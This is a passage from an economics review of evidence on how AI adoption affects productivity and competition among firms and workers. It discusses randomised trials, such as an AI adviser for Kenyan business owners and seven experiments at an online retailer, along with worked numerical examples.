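Heavy spending, though, includes both subscriptions to finished tools and payments for computing power and direct access to language models, which software companies use to build their own products. The employment gains were concentrated in the information sector, so many of the fastest-growing buyers may have been selling AI products to other firms in a booming market. The study doesn't measure productivity. All three researchers work for the companies that supplied the data, so an outside replication would be useful.

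### How much building and renting explain

Small firms gained little in studies where AI came through in-house staff and a great deal where it came as a finished tool. This comparison is weak evidence because the studies differ in many other ways, but renting AI could plausibly close the productivity gap that building it in-house opens. Firooz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which they expect concentration to rise and then fall as cheaper adoption brings in smaller firms.

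The studies differ most obviously in the range of firm sizes they cover. Even the small companies in Babina and colleagues' study are publicly traded and have at least 20 American employees with résumés in the database. Most of the Chinese shops are probably smaller. Nobody has found, in a single dataset, that large and small firms respond differently to the two kinds of AI.

The technology also changed. Before 2019, companies used AI mainly to make predictions from their own records, which favoured those with the most records. A language model is already trained on other people's text, so it can write a product description for a shop that has just opened. A small firm might therefore gain much more from building with language models in 2026 than it would have from renting a prediction system in 2015.

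Competitors can also rent the same tool. An early user may win customers because its photographs look better than its neighbours', but that advantage disappears once every shop has the tool. The first users' gains may therefore overstate what a typical firm will keep. Customers would still benefit from better information and lower costs, and the weakest firms would catch up in the tasks the tool performs, though they might remain behind in everything else.

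On present evidence, rented AI can help very small firms grow, while in-house AI has mostly helped firms that were already of some size. There is much less evidence that either has changed the productivity gap between firms, because the studies with the most convincing designs measure sales or jobs rather than productivity. Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when adopters select themselves, but few follow whole firms.

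### Sellers of AI and its users

When a small firm rents AI, the supplier pays the fixed cost of building it and spreads that cost over many customers, so the advantages of scale may reappear among suppliers. The Chinese merchants depend on one platform, which owns both the models and the pooled data and could later raise the fee to keep more of the gain.

*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD working paper, separates firms that use AI from firms that develop it, and generative AI from other kinds. Use of non-generative AI was not associated with significant increases in market power. Among developers, however, firms with AI patents had faster markup growth, particularly in information and communication technology, where firms sell AI. Sales were also more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated. Start-ups in AI are numerous and well funded, but large established companies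 often buy them.

The distinction between users and developers of AI may help explain why Firooz and colleagues still found rising markups alongside AI hiring after 2018. A company that advertises for AI specialists can be either, and job advertisements don't always show which.

The OECD evidence on generative AI is descriptive and concerns firms' exposure, meaning how much of their work the technology could affect. It points to opportunities for smaller firms and advantages for firms with stronger capabilities. An earlier OECD note suggests that smaller firms might benefit if AI lets less experienced workers do more skilled tasks, because a small team could then enter a market that once required a large and highly qualified staff.

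Comparisons between the largest technology companies and the rest of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large listed American companies, show how much the suppliers of chips, computing and models earn. They reveal little about what happens to a firm that adopts AI. Suppose a retailer pays €10 million a year for an AI service. The supplier's sales rise by €10 million at once, while the retailer's value added falls by the same amount unless the service brings in more sales or reduces its other purchases. Measured productivity therefore rises at the supplier and falls at the retailer as soon as the contract begins, whether or not the service later proves useful.

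## Experiments with AI: who gains among workers and among firms

Randomised trials assign AI by lottery, so ambitious managers are no more likely to get it than others. Most of these trials assign AI to individual workers, because a single employer can run one, while a trial on firms has to recruit hundreds of them. AI usually narrows the gap between strong and weak workers, but in two trials that assigned AI advice or training to whole businesses, it widened the gap between strong and weak businesses.

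### Novices usually gain most

The best-known figures come from a study of customer support that was not strictly a randomised trial. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30–34%, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. Leigh (2026) notes in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that an agent with the assistant and two months' experience did about as well as an unassisted agent with more than six months' experience. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best agents, so beginners were in effect using their methods.

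Randomised trials in other jobs mostly had similar results. The table shows three trials reviewed in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). A standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of a score from the average.

| Work | Participants | Average effect of AI | Stronger and weaker workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business writing | 444 professionals | Quality up 0.45 SD, time down 0.83 SD | Weaker writers gained more |
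| Consulting | 758 consultants | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster | Quality up 43% among weaker consultants, 17% among stronger ones |
| Software | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks | Less experienced developers gained more |

These trials compared people in similar jobs, whom employers had already selected for similar abilities. Cruces and colleagues wanted a wider range of abilities, so in late 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45 from survey panels. The less educated group had finished high school but less than half of any further degree, and the more educated group had finished more than half of one. Each participant read an email from a fictional boss, worked through several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, received an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

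Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher. The assistant raised the more educated group's scores by 0.834 SD and the less educated group's by 1.242 SD, which narrowed the gap to 0.139 SD, a quarter of its original size. All participants then answered further questions without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better on these (by 0.171 SD) than those who had not, but they were still 0.200 SD behind the more educated people who had used it, so some of the catching up depended on having the tool. A gap may have remained even with AI because more educated participants, as seen in the chat logs, wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant better.

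Not every trial favours weaker workers. In Google's own test of AI coding tools, more experienced developers saved more time, according to economist Alex Imas's running review of such studies, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill in questioning the model and checking its answers predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving people a concept map to work from evened out the results, so employers can probably reduce such differences with a standard way of working.

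### From workers to firms

Suppose firm A has eight experienced workers, who each make 10 units an hour, and two novices, who each make 6. Firm B has two experienced workers and eight novices. A new tool raises a novice's output by 30%, to 7.8 units, and does nothing for experienced workers.

| Who uses the tool | Output per worker, firm A | Output per worker, firm B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
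| Neither firm | 9.20 | 6.80 | 1.35 |
| Both firms | 9.56 | 8.24 | 1.16 |
| Only A | 9.56 | 6.80 | 1.41 |
| Only B | 9.20 | 8.24 | 1.12 |

Where workers use the tool, an experienced worker's lead over a novice falls from 67% to 28%. But the gap between the firms still widens if only firm A adopts it.

Across a whole economy, that outcome depends on how much more likely firms like A are to use the tool. The tool raises output by 4% at A and 21% at B, so firms like A would have to be about five times as likely to use it as firms like B before the average gap stopped narrowing. Large American firms are only about 1.7 times as likely to use AI as firms in general. But the two workforces in the example are very different, and the result depends more on who adopts when workforces are more alike. If A had six experienced workers and B had four, firms like A would need to be only about 1.6 times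 as likely to use the tool.

Differences in staff also explain only part of the gap between firms. Frontier manufacturers' lead over laggards in value added per worker is far larger than their lead in wages, which is hard to explain by better workers alone. If A and B had identical staff and A got 35% more from each worker through better organisation, the tool would raise both firms' output by the same percentage, and A would still produce 1.35 times as much per worker as B. A tool like the support assistant, which learns from a company's own best agents, spreads their methods within that company but not to its competitors. Firm A, which has more experienced workers for the tool to learn from, might even end up with the better tool.

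### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

Workers in the trials were also given AI for a set purpose, whereas small business owners have to decide which problem to ask it about and whether to act on the answer. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI on that kind of work with 640 Kenyan owners of businesses such as fast-food shops, poultry farms and computer shops. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

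Half of the owners could ask an adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4 unlimited questions through WhatsApp. The adviser answered each question with three to five practical suggestions and explained how to carry them out. The other half received a standard business guide, so that both groups would be equally inclined to report good news. The researchers surveyed owners about revenue and profits three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, and 97% of owners answered all four later surveys. They combined the answers into one index and, as they had registered beforehand, compared owners who had started above and below the median.

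| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser, SD | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
| Started below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Started above the median | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 |

On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference. In the published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse and may have made stronger ones do over 15% better. If a stronger owner earned 30,000 shillings a month and a weaker one 10,000, changes of that size would raise the ratio of their earnings from 3.0 to 3.8. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. If the stronger owners gained nothing, which is consistent with the data, the ratio would still rise to 3.3.

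The reason for this is less clear. In the 2024 version, Otis and colleagues attributed it to the questions owners asked, because weaker owners had sought help with harder problems. In the published version, they no longer find that the questions or the advice explain the difference, and attribute it to which suggestions owners chose to follow. The later explanation is plausible, because the same list of suggestions can contain good and bad ideas for a particular business. Cutting prices may help a bakery with idle ovens but ruin one that barely covers its costs. A support agent can discard a poor draft in seconds, while an owner may need weeks to discover that a price cut was a mistake.

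This is the most direct evidence that AI can widen a gap between firms even when they all have equal access to it. The businesses were very young and very small, though, and the results rely on owners' own reports of revenue and profits, which do not measure productivity. The adviser ran on a 2023 model, much weaker than those now available. A better model should give fewer bad suggestions, but owners would still have to choose among the good ones.

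### Seven experiments at an online retailer

When the AI does the task itself, owners don't have to act on any advice. Barwick and colleagues found that the smallest shops had the largest proportional gains on a Chinese platform with tools of this kind, though the shops there had chosen to use them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides randomised evidence on similar tools from seven experiments on a large cross-border shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, the platform randomly chose which shoppers saw the version with generative AI and kept prices and other services the same.

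A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. AI-written product descriptions and better interpretation of search queries each raised sales by 2–3%, and at least one use in advertising had no detectable effect. The increases came from more visitors buying something, while the average order size barely changed. Returns and customer ratings did not get worse.

The size of each gain depended on what the AI replaced. Shoppers had no live help before buying until the chatbot was introduced, so its 16.3% gain is relative to no help. The search and description tools added much less because existing systems and staff already did that work. The experiments give only weak evidence that AI helps laggards most, as it should if they have more gaps to fill. Estimates were often larger for smaller and newer sellers, but the differences were too imprecise to distinguish from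 zero.

The experiments cannot show much more about sellers because they assigned the tools to shoppers. Researchers would need to give the tools to only some sellers to see whether those sellers gained at the expense of the rest. The benefits of scale are easier to see for the platform itself. It applied generative AI to a handful of processes in 2023 and to more than 60 by 2025, and the same technical team built all the tools in the seven experiments. Few of the small businesses that sell there could do the same. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform during the project, and another was its employee.

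### Showing start-ups where AI fits

*Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, tests the effect of knowing where to use AI in a trial with 515 start-ups that had equal access to AI tools. All the firms took part in a ten-week online programme in the autumn of 2025 and received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training. A random half also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the other half attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

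The start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also sought 39.5% less outside investment and did not plan to hire more people.

The revenue figure is the least secure of these. The two groups had 255 and 260 firms, and only about a third of all the firms had revenue at the start, according to Buteau's summary of the paper, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. Suppose 85 firms in the comparison group earned $1,000 each during the programme, or $85,000 in all. If the other group earned the same, plus an extra $40,000 at each of two firms, its total would be 1.9 times as large. One participant did go from nothing to $40,000 in ten weeks, as the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports in *Everyone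 Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered the trial as *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* and planned to cap extreme financial figures, which limits the influence of any one firm. They listed revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival six months after the programme, and the paper appeared before the six months were up.

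The largest gains in revenue were at the 90th percentile and above. The comparison is between the most successful firms in each group at the end of the experiment, wherever they began, so it does not show that the firms that started ahead gained most. Still, the training spread the firms' results further apart, even though every trained firm had the same tools and saw the same cases.

The intervention's low cost is encouraging for the wider productivity gap. The firms needed examples, which are easy to pass on, so some of the knowledge that separates good users of AI from poor ones may spread more easily than a competitor's private software. But a start-up has few routines to undo, while an established firm that lags behind would have to retrain staff and replace old systems after seeing the same examples. The trial cannot show whether examples alone would persuade such a firm to do so.

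### What short trials leave out

In all these trials, researchers supplied the tool and often reminded people to use it. Elsewhere, firms and workers decide for themselves, and those who would gain most don't always start using it. Imas notes that managers in one survey use AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff, and that better-paid office workers use it most. A tool that helps novices most in a trial can therefore still widen gaps in practice, as in the example when only firm A adopts it.

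A productivity gain on a single task also translates into a smaller gain in a firm's total output. If writing and analysis take up 30% of a job and AI halves the time they need, the whole job takes 15% less time, and output can rise by at most 18%. Even that requires the rest of the work to keep up, since faster coding achieves little if the code waits a week for review. Firms can remove such bottlenecks by reorganising, but few trials last long enough to show this, and the J-curve implies that a reorganising firm may at first look less productive.

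Short trials can also miss losses that develop slowly. Imas describes an experiment in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help finished only about two minutes sooner, and they later scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without it. If novices at firm B learn less on the job because they rely on the tool for part of their thinking, B will have fewer experienced workers in a few years and will depend more on the tool. Cruces and colleagues found no such loss in their follow-up questions, but they asked those questions minutes after a short task.

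The trials on firms involve too few businesses to change prices in their markets, whether a few hundred owners spread across Kenya or start-ups scattered around the world. The results therefore show what a business gains or loses from AI while most of its rivals carry on as before. Fang and colleagues note that competition could offset the sales gains they found once the whole industry uses AI, but that using it in many processes at once could increase the gains.

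Some trials now under way will follow firms for longer. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (AEA RCT Registry) offers half of a group of micro-entrepreneurs a course on generative AI and collects data on revenue and profits six months later. Another trial, registered by Aristidou and colleagues (2025) as *AI Adoption*, compares ways of encouraging small and medium-sized British firms to use AI and runs to the end of 2026. It will take revenue and employee numbers partly from official company records, so its measure of sales per employee should not depend entirely on what owners report.
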